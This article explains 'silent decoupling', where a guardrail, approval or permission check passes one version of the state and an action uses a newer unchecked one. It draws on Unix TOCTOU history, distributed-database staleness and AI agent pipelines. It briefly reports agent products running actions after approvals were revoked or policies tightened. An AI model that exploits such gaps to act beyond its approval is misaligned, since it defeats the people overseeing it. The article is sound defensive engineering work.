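# Silent decoupling: when a safety check verifies old state and decisions use newer, unchecked state

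## Background: checks, shared state and the order of events

Silent decoupling is a failure in which a safety check passes one version of a system's state, the system acts on a later, unchecked version, and nothing compares the two. It can happen even when the check works correctly. Security researchers described the underlying problem in the 1970s in mainframe operating systems. It matters for AI because an AI product usually consists of several programs that work on shared information, and a long time can pass between a check and the action that depends on it.

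### A small AI pipeline

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant that can pay refunds. A customer writes that a parcel never arrived and asks for a refund. An application server collects the message and the order's record and puts them into a prompt. A language model reads the prompt and proposes a tool call, a structured instruction to another program, in this case to refund order 1182. A guardrail, a program that screens a model's inputs or outputs, checks the proposal and either allows or blocks it. If the guardrail allows it, a payment tool pays the refund.

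| Part | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Application server | customer's message, order record, refund policy | prompt |
| Model | prompt, model weights, cached work from earlier requests | proposed tool call |
| Guardrail | proposed tool call, order record, refund policy, customer's permissions | pass or block |
| Payment tool | the guardrail's answer, proposed tool call, payment account | payment, updated order record |

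A check is any step that examines state and returns a verdict on whether something may proceed. The guardrail performs a check, and a manager's approval and a pre-release evaluation of a new model are also checks. The decision is the downstream step that relies on the verdict, in this case the payment. State is everything the safety of the decision depends on, including the model's weights, the customer's permissions and the order record. Whenever any of it changes, the state moves to a new version.

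The guardrail reads the order record at 10:00:02, finds no earlier refund and returns a pass. At 10:00:05, an employee on the phone with the same customer refunds the order by hand. At 10:00:09, the payment tool acts on the pass and pays a second refund. The guardrail's verdict was correct for the record at 10:00:02, but the record changed before the tool paid.

The check-use window runs from the moment the guardrail reads the state to the commit, when the decision takes effect and other parts of the system can see it. Here it lasted seven seconds. Because the window opens when the guardrail reads the state rather than when it returns a result, a slow check alone widens it.

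### Copies, races and atomic steps

The shop could pay twice even if both programs read the order at the same instant, because they might read different copies of it. A copy does not change with its original unless a program updates it. The prompt contains a copy of the order record as the application server found it, and the model keeps reasoning from that copy even if the record in the database changes.

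A cache is a copy of data that a program keeps so that it doesn't have to fetch or compute the data again. If the guardrail keeps the refund policy in memory and reloads it every ten minutes, and the shop tightens a rule at noon, the guardrail may not have the new rule until 12:10. A replica is a full copy of a database or service on another machine. Operators keep replicas so that the service can keep running when a machine fails and can handle more reads at once. In many designs, a change reaches the main copy first and the replicas a little later.

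Timing can also cause errors when there is only one copy of the data. A race condition exists when the result depends on the order or timing of events that the programmer does not control. Suppose the shop allows 50 refunds a day and has counted 49 so far. Two payment tools read the count at nearly the same time. Because 49 is below the limit, each tool pays a refund, adds one to 49 and writes 50. The shop has now paid 51 refunds, but its counter shows 50. If the tools had run one after the other, the second would have read 50 and stopped.

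The solution is to make the read, the test and the write atomic, which means running them as a single step so that nothing can change between them. Processors and databases provide atomic operations such as compare-and-swap, which writes a new value only if the old one is still in place. An atomic operation protects only the data it covers, so the shop's database can update its own counter atomically but cannot stop a parcel company's tracking page from changing during the update.

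### The classic file example

The textbook case comes from Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux in all but name. A Unix administrator can mark a program so that it runs with the privileges of its owner instead of those of the person who started it. Many such programs belong to root, the account that can read and change any file. When one of them saves a file for an ordinary user, it must first check whether that user could have written there without the program's help. It can do this with access, a system call (a request from a program to the kernel, the core of the operating system) that first appeared in 1979. The program calls access to test the file and then calls open to open it.

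Bishop and Dilger, in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, published in 1996, set out how this goes wrong:

1. The program calls access with the name /tmp/X. The name leads to a file that the user may write to, so the kernel returns a pass.
2. The user deletes /tmp/X and creates a link with the same name that leads to /etc/passwd, the system's password file.
3. The program calls open with the name /tmp/X. Since it runs as root, the call succeeds, and the program now holds the password file.
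4. The program writes the user's text into it.

With the right text in that file, the user can become root. Several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw in the code that logged a session to a file. Both system calls behaved as documented. In 1994, James, a contributor to the Bugtraq security mailing list, explained that with access "the information it returns you is what was true", which may no longer be true by the next line of the program.

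The trouble arises because a path name such as /tmp/X is a set of directions. On each call, the kernel starts again at the top of the file system, looks up one directory after another, and uses whatever it finds at the end. The designers of Unix deliberately made the link between name and file changeable because people need to rename and replace files.

Bishop and Dilger put the resulting exposure into a formula. Let w(I, x) be true if some untrusted user can change what the name x refers to during the interval I. Then for a file f inside directories d₁ to dₙ,

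w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ w(I, d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f)

where ∨ means "or". A single changeable directory anywhere along the path is enough to make the whole name unreliable.

Unix programs can also refer to a file by its file descriptor, a number the kernel returns when a process opens the file. The descriptor belongs to that process and refers directly to the file, and no other process can redirect it. A program that keeps using the descriptor therefore keeps working on the same file, even if someone gives the old name to a different one. But the file's contents can still change, so an attacker who can edit the file can alter what the program reads without tampering with names.

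AI pipelines use many names in this sense. "Order 1182" refers to whatever the record contains at lookup. A web address refers to whatever the server returns for that request, and the model label "latest" refers to the most recently released model. The result of checking what a name referred to an hour ago still holds only if nothing relevant has changed since.

### Where the term comes from

Security researchers call this kind of flaw time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU (TOCTTOU in many older papers). *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, by Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, traces the idea to W. S. McPhee, who wrote about the integrity of an IBM mainframe operating system in 1974. McPhee described an interval between a validity check and its associated operation, during which another task can deliberately change the checked values.

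The phrase itself was in use by April 1976, when it appeared in *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin and colleagues, 1976), a study of three operating systems for the US National Bureau of Standards. In the study's example, a user asks the system to read data into an area of memory. The system checks that the area belongs to the user and queues the request because the device is busy. While the request waits, the user changes the stored address to point into the operating system's own memory. When the device becomes free, the system overwrites its own instructions with the user's data.

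Abbott and colleagues also described a version in which the gap between check and use could last far longer. Some systems saved a running program's state to a file so that the program could restart from that point after an interruption. The file recorded the program's privileges, and the user could edit it, so a program could restart with more privileges than the system had ever granted it.

The file race appeared in print much later. Dean and Hu, in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (2004), looked for its first description and did not find one, although Dean remembered the race as folklore among programmers in the late 1980s. A public security advisory documented the xterm case in 1993. Bishop and Dilger then gave the subject its standard treatment, in which an exploitable flaw needs two conditions. The program must leave an interval between two steps, the second of which relies on the first,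 and someone untrusted must be able to change the relevant object during that interval. The same code would have done no harm if /tmp/X had been in a directory that the attacker could not alter, so the programmer cannot tell from the code alone whether it is safe.

This work focused on attacks, so it described deliberate changes. The same mechanism can operate without an attacker, as it did when an employee refunded order 1182 by telephone as part of their ordinary job.

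### Why checking again does not close the gap

Dean and Hu proved that checking more than once does not solve the access problem if the program has only separate calls for testing a name and for opening it, and if the attacker can win any race. Security researchers usually make the second assumption.

The proof represents the program's calls as a string of letters, with *a* for every permission test and *o* for every other call. The attacker makes the file name point to a permitted file just before each *a* and to the forbidden file just after it. Every test then examines the permitted file, and every other call uses the same forbidden one, so the results are never inconsistent, however many calls the program makes. Dean and Hu extend the result to any setting with no atomic operation that both checks an object and acquires it.

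One solution is to have the kernel check permission and open the file in the same system call, which is atomic, unlike a sequence of calls. CS50's *access, faccessat, faccessat2*, an online copy of the Linux manual page for `access`, describes a method in which the program temporarily takes on the user's identity and then opens the file. The drawback, according to Dean and Hu, is portability, since the calls that switch identity behave differently across Unix systems and can fail without any error.

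One proposal assumes a weaker attacker, who wins each race only with probability p. The program tests and opens the file once, then repeats the pair k more times, confirming each time that it has opened the same file. These 2k + 2 calls have 2k + 1 gaps between them, and the attacker has to win a race in every gap. If the races are independent, the attacker's chance of success is about p to the power 2k + 1. When p is one in ten and k is 2, that is one in 100,000.

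Tsafrir and colleagues recount that another team broke the defence about a year later, in 2005, with what they called a filesystem maze. This was a path name designed to be so laborious to follow that the kernel had to keep fetching parts of it from disk. The attacker could watch the kernel's progress and swap the files at the right moments, which pushed p close to one. Tsafrir and colleagues later built a defence that withstands mazes. Still, a window can't be dismissed as too short to matter, because whoever gains from a change may also be able to lengthen the window for making it.

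### The longer interval in AI pipelines

In Dean and Hu's test program, fifteen machine instructions separated the two system calls. In an AI agent, the corresponding gap includes a model's reasoning. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap in agents that operate a web browser. The agent captures the current page, a language model interprets it and chooses an action, and the agent then applies that action to the live page. The delay can last seconds, and sometimes longer, because the model may have to work through a long context, take several rounds of prompting or consult other tools. Meanwhile, the page's own scripts and timers keep running, so the page may have changed by the time the agent clicks.

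The agent also cannot observe a page and click on it in one atomic step. Jiang and colleagues point out that browsers have no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page while choosing an action. Human users never needed one, and freezing pages would spoil the responsiveness that modern sites depend on.

Human approval lengthens the interval further. If the shop requires a manager to approve every refund above 500 dollars, a request that arrives at six in the evening may wait until nine the next morning, when the manager reads a summary that the model wrote fifteen hours earlier. Overnight, the parcel may have turned up, a colleague may have settled the claim, or engineers may have replaced the model or changed the refund policy. A database can lock a record for the fraction of a second that an atomic step takes, but locking this one until morning would keep everyone else from working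 on the order and would not stop the parcel from moving.

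## What silent decoupling is, and what it is not

When the manager approves the waiting refund at nine in the morning, the approval covers the order as the model's summary described it at six the evening before. The payment tool pays against the order as it stands at nine. Call the state at six version v and the state at nine version w. Silent decoupling occurs when three conditions hold together:

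- The latest passing verdict covers version v.
- The decision uses version w, which differs from v.
- Nothing in the decision's path compares v with w.

The phrase is a description and not an established term. Researchers who study the same problem use other names for it.

Version w is usually the newer one, because time has passed since the check, but it can also be older. If the guardrail reads the main database and the payment tool reads a replica that has not yet received the latest change, the tool acts on an older version, which the guardrail's verdict does not cover. Both versions can also exist from the start, as when a company evaluates one build of a model and releases another.

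A comparison counts only if it includes the part of the state that changed and can still stop the decision. A log that records both versions for a later audit does not stop the refund. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software deployment whose only approval the owner then revokes. The service checks that the software version is unchanged but does not check the approval, so it deploys the software. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse case, produced on a coding system in which several sessions share files. One session held an approval to write to a file while another session saved a newer revision of it. Before the write, the system checked who was asking, the path, the operation and the version of the permission, but not the file's current revision, so the old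 write replaced the newer work.

*Incremental Consistency Execution for Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (2026) writes a fuller comparison as a formula. Let Δ be the set of input facts whose version has changed between the start of a computation and its commit:

Δ = { k : version of k at start ≠ version of k at commit }

The system commits if Δ is empty or if every fact in Δ meets one of two conditions. For payments and other irreversible actions, it always repeats the authorization and safety checks at commit. In these terms, silent decoupling means that Δ contains a relevant fact and no program on the path computes Δ.

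### Related terms

Four terms in current papers come close to silent decoupling:

- TOCTOU, as Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, apply it to AI agents, means that an agent reads state in one step and acts on it in the next, after something else has changed it.
- Stale authorization, a term from Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, means that a system acts on an "allow" after the state that justified it has changed.
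- Verdict staleness, which Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, define for guardrails, means that an approval has lost its validity by the time the system uses it.
- Consumer-time validity, the term of Zhang and colleagues, names the property that is missing: state or permission must still be valid when the component that relies on it does so.

Santos-Grueiro uses the term "temporal authority divergence" for cases where a justification was valid when the agent prepared a request but is no longer valid at commit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses a broader term, "authorization decay", for authority that becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as a task goes on. For example, an access token that outlives its task is a case of authorization decay even if no record has changed.

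These terms differ mainly in what goes out of date. Peng and Wu focus on the data behind a policy decision, such as a budget that two agents share, while Shraga and colleagues focus on the approval itself. Consumer-time validity is the broadest of the four because it can fail even if nothing changes later. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a model-serving program reused cached data that another program had never finished writing. Only the definition of silent decoupling depends on whether the system compares the two versions, because that comparison determines whether anyone gets a chance to stop the action.

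### The four premises behind a pass

People who rely on a check usually reason that the proposal passed, so it is safe to use. That conclusion follows if four premises are true:

1. Correctness: the property that the check tests held in the version it checked.
2. Coverage: the check read everything that safety depends on.
3. Continuity: the decision uses the same version, or every change since the check preserved the property.
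4. Order: the decision waited for the verdict.

Each can fail while the other three hold, and the refund for order 1182 can go wrong in all four ways.

Correctness fails if the order record already shows a refund at 10:00:02 and the guardrail misses it. The verdict is wrong, and the shop needs a better guardrail. Comparing versions would not help, because nothing changes before the payment and so v and w are the same.

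Wrong and stale verdicts are easy to confuse in measurements, because both end with a bad action that a check approved. Shraga and colleagues separated them in simulations of systems that adjust themselves while running, including a sensor network that should lose no more than 10% of its data packets. They retested each proposed adjustment to the network on its state eight control steps later. Of the adjustments that four language models had approved, 11.5% to 36.8% broke the limit by then, depending on the model. Those figures include both approvals that were wrong from the start and approvals that went stale. In a separate run, the researchers replaced the language model with a fixed rule-checker whose verdicts they counted as correct by definition. After eight steps, 24% of its approvals no longer held, which only staleness could explain. This result comes from one simulated network and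 one simple rule, but it shows that a check can be right every time and still let through many bad actions.

Coverage fails if the bank listed the customer's card as stolen last week and the guardrail never checks that list. The guardrail is right about everything it reads, and nothing changes afterwards. The check is incomplete, but this is not silent decoupling, because the verdict and the payment concern the same version. If the bank instead adds the card at 10:00:05, the state moves from v to w and silent decoupling occurs as well. A comparison limited to the data the guardrail read would still miss the change.

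Peng and Wu state the coverage requirement for systems that protect a decision until it takes effect. Let P be the data that the policy reads, R the data that the action reads, W the data that the action writes, and S the data that the system locks, reserves or checks again. Then

P ∪ R ∪ W ⊆ S

so S must include everything in the other three sets. Making S too large is safe but forces unrelated actions to wait for one another. Leaving something out removes the guarantee. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested what happens then. Their guard re-evaluated a written list of safety conditions at the moment of each database write. In scripted tests it allowed no unsafe write among the hazards on its list, and it missed all five of the additional hazards that the list left out.

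Continuity fails in the original story, where an employee refunds the order by telephone at 10:00:05, after the check, and the payment tool refunds it again at 10:00:09. The guardrail read the relevant record and judged it correctly, and the tool waited for the result before paying. This is the central case of silent decoupling, as long as nothing compares the record at the time of payment with the record that was checked.

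Order fails if the payment tool issues a refund at 10:00:04 while the guardrail is still checking it, and the guardrail returns a pass two seconds later. The refund turns out to be fine, but a block would have come too late to stop it. No passing verdict existed when the tool paid, so there is no version v, and the payment was unchecked. An order failure becomes silent decoupling when the tool relies on an older pass instead of waiting for the new one, for example by reusing yesterday's pass for the same purchase.

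### Failures that look similar

A check and a decision can share the same old data. Suppose the assistant and the guardrail both read a replica that is a minute behind the main database. The assistant writes that a parcel is in Leeds, the guardrail confirms this against the replica, and the application shows the sentence to the customer, although the van carrying the parcel left Leeds thirty seconds ago. The information is outdated, but this is not silent decoupling, because the check and the decision used the same version. Comparing their versions would find a match, so the assistant and the guardrail need a fresher source to fix the problem.

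A payment is different because it takes money from the live account, regardless of which copy the payment tool has read. If the guardrail and the tool both read the lagging replica and the main record already shows a refund, the second payment acts on a state that the guardrail never checked. This is silent decoupling, and only a comparison with the live record can detect it.

Gradual drift in input data is another problem related to silent decoupling but distinct from it. Over a year, customers may start to phrase their requests differently, and a guardrail that engineers tuned on last year's messages will make more mistakes. But the guardrail still checks each new message, and the payment tool acts on that same message.

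The boundary is less clear for a pre-release evaluation, whose single verdict has to cover months of use. It makes more sense to count only versions that somebody can identify, because the outside environment is part of the state and every new turn of phrase could otherwise count as a new version. If the shop starts selling in a second country on 1 June, engineers can name the state before and after that date and tell that an evaluation from May does not cover June. With slow drift, nobody can say when v became w, so there is no pair of versions to compare, and tracking the inputs statistically is more useful.

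Finally, a system may detect the mismatch and refuse to continue. *AstronOS* (2026) describes a runtime for agents that work on long tasks. The runtime numbers each revision of a case file and stores that number with every request for analysis. When the result comes back, the runtime loads the latest revision. If the numbers no longer match, it records that it did not interpret the result. The case file had changed, as in the refund example, but here the consequence is a wasted analysis and an entry in the record that explains it.

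### Hard cases

A value can change and then change back. Suppose a manager approves a refund of $80 at 10:00, withdraws the approval at 10:05, and approves a refund of $30 on the same order at 10:10. The "approved" field has gone from yes to no and back to yes. A payment tool that still holds the original request reads "yes" at 10:12 and pays $80. Programmers call this the ABA problem. It can defeat compare-and-swap, which checks only the current value.

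This counts as silent decoupling because a version is a point in the state's history, so the second "yes" belongs to a different version from the first. *Global Coherence* (2026) reports a small experiment in which eight sources each fed three derived documents, and every document recorded its source's revision. Between planning and commit, the researchers reissued one source as a new revision with the same value, which left three documents citing a superseded revision. Checks that used only current values let the unsafe commit through in all 8 cases, while two guards that reread the revision history at commit let it through in none. The researchers built the pipeline to produce this situation, so the result confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs in practice.

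Sometimes the state changes and the action stays safe. Suppose the customer may receive $500 in refunds this year, and another refund lowers the remaining allowance to $300 before the tool pays $40. Zheng and colleagues call such a change predicate-preserving, where the predicate is the list of conditions that make the action safe. They call a change that breaks those conditions invalidating. In their example, an agent has read that a data snapshot passed validation and is ready for promotion. An audit update could move the snapshot from version 17 to version 18 and leave it ready. A failed validation could also move it to version 18, but then the agent should no longer promote it.

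If nothing compares the versions, the harmless change is silent decoupling too. Continuity holds, so the action is safe, but no part of the system has established this, and the same path would have let the failed validation through. Silent decoupling causes harm only when the change also invalidates the check's result. Case counts should therefore separate harmless changes from invalidating ones. A guard that stops at every new version number will also stop safe actions.

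*Authority at Commit Time* (2026) treats a database change as creating a new version of the relevant state only if it affects a proposal's declared dependencies. An agent may therefore work from an old snapshot if only unrelated data has changed since. But a matching version number for the whole system is not enough if one of the dependencies differs.

Silent decoupling can also occur when a guardrail applies an outdated policy to current data. For example, the shop tightens its refund rule at noon, but the guardrail does not reload the rule until 12:10. At 12:05 the guardrail reads the live order record, applies the old rule and returns a pass, and the tool pays at once. The policy is part of the state, and the guardrail last read it before noon, so the check-use window for the policy opened then, even though the payment immediately followed the check. The new rule is in force when the tool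 pays, but the guardrail checked the order only against the old one.

The same mismatch can arise when the guardrail checks an action against the current policy, but the policy changes before the action runs. Santos-Grueiro's collection of security advisories includes one for OpenClaw, an AI agent product that ran a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) addresses such cases by recording in each authorization the version of the rules and approvals behind it. The program that enforces the authorization rejects it if a required version is out of date or cannot be verified. If the shop decides that the new rule applies only to orders placed after noon, the old rule still governs order 1182 and the verdict based on it remains valid.

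The last hard case is text that appears on screen while its check is still running. In November 2023, Microsoft described an option for its Azure OpenAI service that runs content filters alongside the model's output. It warned that the filtering signal arrives late, so an application may deliver some harmful text first. Suppose the filter has passed the first 600 characters of an answer and the application already shows 900. This meets the definition of silent decoupling, because the latest passing verdict covers only the 600-character version and the application shows the longer one without waiting for the filter to catch up. That verdict is weak evidence about the longer version, since an answer can open harmlessly and turn into dangerous instructions in its last third. Before the filter returns its first verdict, however, no version has passed, and the application is showing unchecked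 text. A later block can remove the text from the screen, but the reader may already have read or copied it.

### Relation to TOCTOU

Most of the cases above are TOCTOU under a new name, as a security engineer could object. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Its TOCTOU entry, *CWE-367*, describes a product that checks a resource before using it, although the resource can change in between "in a way that invalidates the results of the check". That definition is not limited to files or to one programming language, and it fits the double refund exactly. Jiang and colleagues applied the term to changing web pages without changing its meaning. TOCTOU does not require an attacker either, since Lilienthal and Hong's definition allows any external process to make the change.

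Shraga and colleagues justify their own term by saying that earlier work rechecks external state or evidence of authority, while they study how long an approval lasts. The distinction is thin, since an approval expires because the state behind it changes, and they themselves call TOCTOU the closest structural analogue.

There are two better reasons for a separate name. CWE-367 describes a weakness in a product, where state can change between the check and the use, while silent decoupling describes what happened in one decision. A product can have the weakness for years without ever acting on a version that no verdict covers, so the number of vulnerable programs differs from the number of affected decisions. MITRE's definition also requires the change to invalidate the check, so it excludes harmless changes that take the same unguarded path.

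The largest difference is that MITRE classes TOCTOU as a kind of race condition, which implies a change between check and use. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 advisories for flaws that vendors had fixed in OpenClaw and the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. In each, the product did something that the user's approval or the operator's policy did not cover, but something had changed between check and use in only five. Vendors gave the TOCTOU label, CWE-367, to four of those five and to none of the other twelve.

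Most of those twelve are not silent decoupling either. In one, Cursor displayed a command for approval without its hidden arguments, which is a failure of coverage. But one Claude Code advisory meets the definition. The user approved a plugin at one exact revision, and the product ran the newest revision on a branch with the same name. Both revisions could exist throughout, so nothing had to change between the approval and the run. A company that evaluates one model build and releases another makes the same mistake, and "race" is a poor word for it. When something does change between check and use, TOCTOU remains the better name, because engineers already know it and can draw on fifty years of work on it.

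## How copies of state fall out of step in distributed systems

A distributed system is a group of machines that work together over a network. Large online services run on such systems and keep many copies of the same data, so a check can easily read one copy while the decision uses another. *Skybridge* (Lyerly, Pruett and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta, the owner of Facebook, divides its main database into millions of slices, called shards, and keeps dozens of copies around the world.

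A service that updates every copy before confirming a write has to wait for the most distant data centre each time. Many services therefore confirm a write as soon as the main copy has it and update the other copies afterwards. They offer eventual consistency, which means that if writes stop, all copies will agree at some point, but nothing limits how long that takes.

### How copies diverge

The simplest cause is replication lag, the delay between a write to the main copy and its arrival at a replica. If the guardrail reads a replica that doesn't yet include a first refund, it can approve a second, which the payment tool then pays from the live account.

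Lag at Meta ranges from milliseconds to hours, according to Lyerly and colleagues. It can come from an overloaded server, a congested network link or a shard that receives unusually many writes. One developer wrote a loop that queried the database for up to 40 minutes until the expected data appeared. Lag also caused an outage in a system that enforces Meta's content rules. Its tasks could not find data that web requests had just written, so they kept retrying until they clogged the queues. Engineers notice a failure like that because the tasks cannot continue without the missing data. Lag is harder to notice in a guardrail that looks for an earlier refund, because the guardrail returns a pass when the record is missing.

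A cache can keep supplying a value after its source has changed, as when the guardrail kept applying the old refund rule after noon while the payment tool paid from the live account. Engineers usually give each cached item a time to live (TTL), after which the cache discards it, or have the database notify the cache of changes. With a TTL, a cache keeps some outdated data too long and discards other data that has not changed. Notifications avoid this, but only for caches that receive them. Some of Meta's standby caches subscribe to a shard's changes only when its traffic passes a threshold, and Lyerly and colleagues call these caches a frequent source of stale data.

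*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measures the effect in a system that executes an AI agent's actions only if they carry a valid certificate. The program that executes them polls a revocation service every five seconds and caches the answer for five seconds. The researchers queued certified actions, revoked the certificates and measured the time until the program rejected every request, which was 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 at most. The average is about half the polling interval, as expected if revocations fall at random between two polls.

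Some copies are periodic snapshots. If the shop exports its list of blocked customers every midnight and the guardrail reads the export, a customer whom the shop blocks at nine in the morning will keep passing until the next export, while the payment tool works on the customer's live account. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google handles this in its system for storing and checking permissions. The system, also called Zanzibar, builds an index of large nested groups from periodic snapshots and then adds every later change to it. One change of membership can produce tens of thousands of index updates.

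Queues can delay updates or deliver them in the wrong order. Suppose a manager approves a refund and withdraws the approval a minute later. If the two messages travel through different queues, the withdrawal may arrive first. A guardrail that keeps the last message it receives will then have "approved" in its own copy, while the main record, which the payment tool uses, shows "withdrawn". Unlike ordinary lag, this error remains after the queues empty, until someone changes the refund's status again. Strict ordering prevents the error but adds lag. At Meta, the rules that guarantee ordered delivery often delay updates.

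Finally, two programs may write at the same time, as with the shop's refund counter. If two administrators edit an access list at once, the second works from a copy made before the first one's change and may restore access that the first just removed. Zanzibar prevents this with a conditional write, which succeeds only if a marker entry has not changed since the read.

*WriteGuards* (2026) addresses a related race in systems where one server at a time owns a range of data and caches it. After ownership moves to another server, a delayed write from the old owner can still reach the database. A check that reads the new owner's cache would miss this write, but a decision that reads the database would use it. *WriteGuards* tags each write with a small value tied to the current owner, so the database can reject late writes.

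### The "new enemy" problem

Google Drive, Photos, YouTube and many other services use Zanzibar to find out whether a user may open something. It holds more than two trillion access entries and keeps copies of them in dozens of locations. A server in one region can therefore check a list that somebody has already changed in another. Pang and colleagues call the most worrying result the "new enemy" problem:

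1. Alice removes Bob from a document's access list.
2. Alice asks Charlie to add new content to the document.
3. Bob opens the document. A server checks a copy of the access list from before his removal and returns a pass.
4. The application shows Bob the current document, including Charlie's addition.

The check read the old list and the application read the new content. Bob never had permission to see that content. If the application had also read the old content, he would have seen only what he could have read before his removal.

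The problem can also involve two changes to access lists. Alice removes Bob from a folder and then asks Charlie to move new documents into it, where they inherit the folder's access list. If a server has received the move but not the removal, Bob can read the new documents. The software cannot always detect that one change led to the other, because Alice may have asked Charlie by telephone.

Checking the latest list every time would prevent both cases. But each check would then need slow communication between continents, and checks would fail whenever that communication did. Google instead uses a consistency token, which it calls a zookie. Zanzibar's database gives each change to an access list a timestamp, with the help of synchronized clocks, so that a change always has a later timestamp than the changes that led to it. The token then works as follows:

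1. When Charlie saves the new content, the application asks Zanzibar whether he may edit the document. Zanzibar checks the latest list and returns a zookie with the pass. The zookie encodes the timestamp of the list that Zanzibar used.
2. The application stores the zookie and the new content together in one atomic write.
3. When Bob opens the document, the application sends the stored zookie with its request. Zanzibar may use any copy of the list that is at least as recent as the zookie.

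In terms of timestamps,

t(removal) < t(zookie) ≤ t(list used for Bob's check)

so the list must include Bob's removal, and Zanzibar denies him access. In the folder case, the order of the timestamps is enough. A check that uses an early list does not yet see the documents inherit the folder's permissions, and a check that uses a later list sees both the move and the removal.

A zookie sets only a lower limit on freshness. If Alice removes Bob and nobody edits the document afterwards, the stored zookie is older than the removal, and Bob may still be able to read the old content for a short time. This does limited harm, since he could already have copied it. An outdated check would do more harm in the refund example, because a revoked permission should stop the next payment even if the order has not changed. Zookies also work only if every application stores and sends them. If a request has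 no zookie, Zanzibar uses a reasonably recent list, which may still predate the removal.

The lower limit keeps most checks fast because Zanzibar can usually answer from a nearby copy. Pang and colleagues measured response times over seven days in December 2018, separating requests by the age of their zookies:

| Age of the zookie | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 seconds | 3.0 ms | 9.5 ms | 15.0 ms |
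| Less than 10 seconds | 2.9 ms | 60.0 ms | 76.3 ms |

Checks with recent zookies often had to fetch data from another region, which explains the slower 5%. These checks were about a hundred times rarer than checks with older zookies. The delays therefore occurred mainly just after someone had changed the content, which is also when an old access list is most dangerous.

### How stale the copies are

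Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums*, estimated how often databases of that period returned old data. They studied databases that keep N replicas of each item, confirm a write after W replicas have acknowledged it, and answer a read after R replicas have replied. If R + W is greater than N, the two groups must overlap, and at least one reply contains the latest confirmed write. Many operators chose smaller groups for speed. If the groups are random and the write spreads no further, the chance that a read misses it is

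p = C(N − W, R) / C(N, R)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. With three replicas and R = W = 1, p is two thirds.

Real databases do much better because they send each write to all three replicas and merely stop waiting after the first acknowledgment. The other two usually receive it soon afterwards. A read returns old data only if it overtakes the write on the way to the replica that replies first. To estimate how often this happens, Bailis and colleagues took summaries of response times from LinkedIn and from Yammer, a social network for companies, fitted distributions to them and simulated the messages. They also tested the simulator against a real three-server database and found an average error of 0.28%. With R = W = 1, the simulations gave these results:

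| Simulated system | Chance of current data right after a write | Wait for a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, solid-state drives | 97.4% | 1.85 ms |
| LinkedIn, spinning disks | 43.9% | 45.5 ms |
| Yammer | 89.3% | 1,364 ms |

Yammer's system starts out far better than LinkedIn's on spinning disks but takes thirty times as long to reach 99.9%, because a few of its writes are very slow. The last column matters more for a safety check, since an occasional long delay can do damage even when the average is good. The simulations did not include machine failures. Yammer ran its database with R = W = 2, so its row describes a faster setting that it did not use.

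For *Existential Consistency* (2015), Lu, Veeraraghavan and colleagues recorded all Facebook requests to one in every million objects over 12 days in August 2015, more than 2.7 billion requests. They looked for reads whose results would have been impossible if Facebook had kept a single, instantly updated copy of its data. They found 3,628 of these anomalies (0.00039%) in 937 million reads of items such as posts and user profiles. The rate was 0.00070% for reads of links between items, such as "likes". Both rates are lower bounds, because the researchers widened each request's time span by 35 milliseconds at either end to allow for inaccurate clocks.

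These rates are low partly because most of the data rarely changed. Only one in 450 operations on items was a write, and three quarters of the sampled items had no writes during the study. Among items with both reads and writes, the anomaly rate was almost four times as high. A guardrail mostly reads records that an agent is about to act on, so the overall rate probably understates its risk. Lu and colleagues mention that, despite the low average, Facebook kept a few kinds of data, including passwords, in a separate system that behaves like a single copy.

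Inconsistency can also rise above the average during an incident. Facebook's monitoring regularly sent the same read to all of its caches and compared the results. After one incident delayed the messages that make caches discard old data, about 10% of requests for photo comments could return different results depending on which cache a user reached.

Meta has published newer figures for the caches in those two studies. Meta (2022) reported that it had raised their consistency, by one measure, from 99.9999% to 99.99999999%. Lyerly and colleagues used a more direct test, in which a program sampled writes and read each one back two seconds later from every group of caches in every region. Over seven days, 99.993% of reads returned current data, so about 7 in 100,000 were stale. This rate is higher than the one Lu and colleagues found, but the newer test counted only reads of something that had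 changed two seconds earlier, while the older study counted every read, so the difference does not mean that the caches got worse.

That makes the newer figure more useful for estimating the risk after a change. Lyerly and colleagues added Skybridge, a separate, lighter channel that notifies caches of recently changed items. This raised consistency to 99.9993% when caches could still return unproven data under heavy load, and to 99.99998% when they failed closed.

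### Delays in permission changes

Changes to permissions in cloud services can take far longer to reach every server. According to Google Cloud's documentation page *Access change propagation*, a change to an access policy typically takes two minutes to take effect, and potentially seven minutes or longer. Changes to group membership take several minutes, potentially hours, and removing someone from a group generally takes longer than adding someone. This is worse for safety than the reverse, because a late removal leaves access open.

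Joe Leon of the security company Aikido tested how long a Google API key, a code that lets a program use services such as Google's Gemini models, keeps working after a user deletes it. In ten trials, described in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (2026), he deleted a key and then sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. During this time, some servers checked the key against an outdated copy of Google's records and then gave access to the project's live data, which could include uploaded files.

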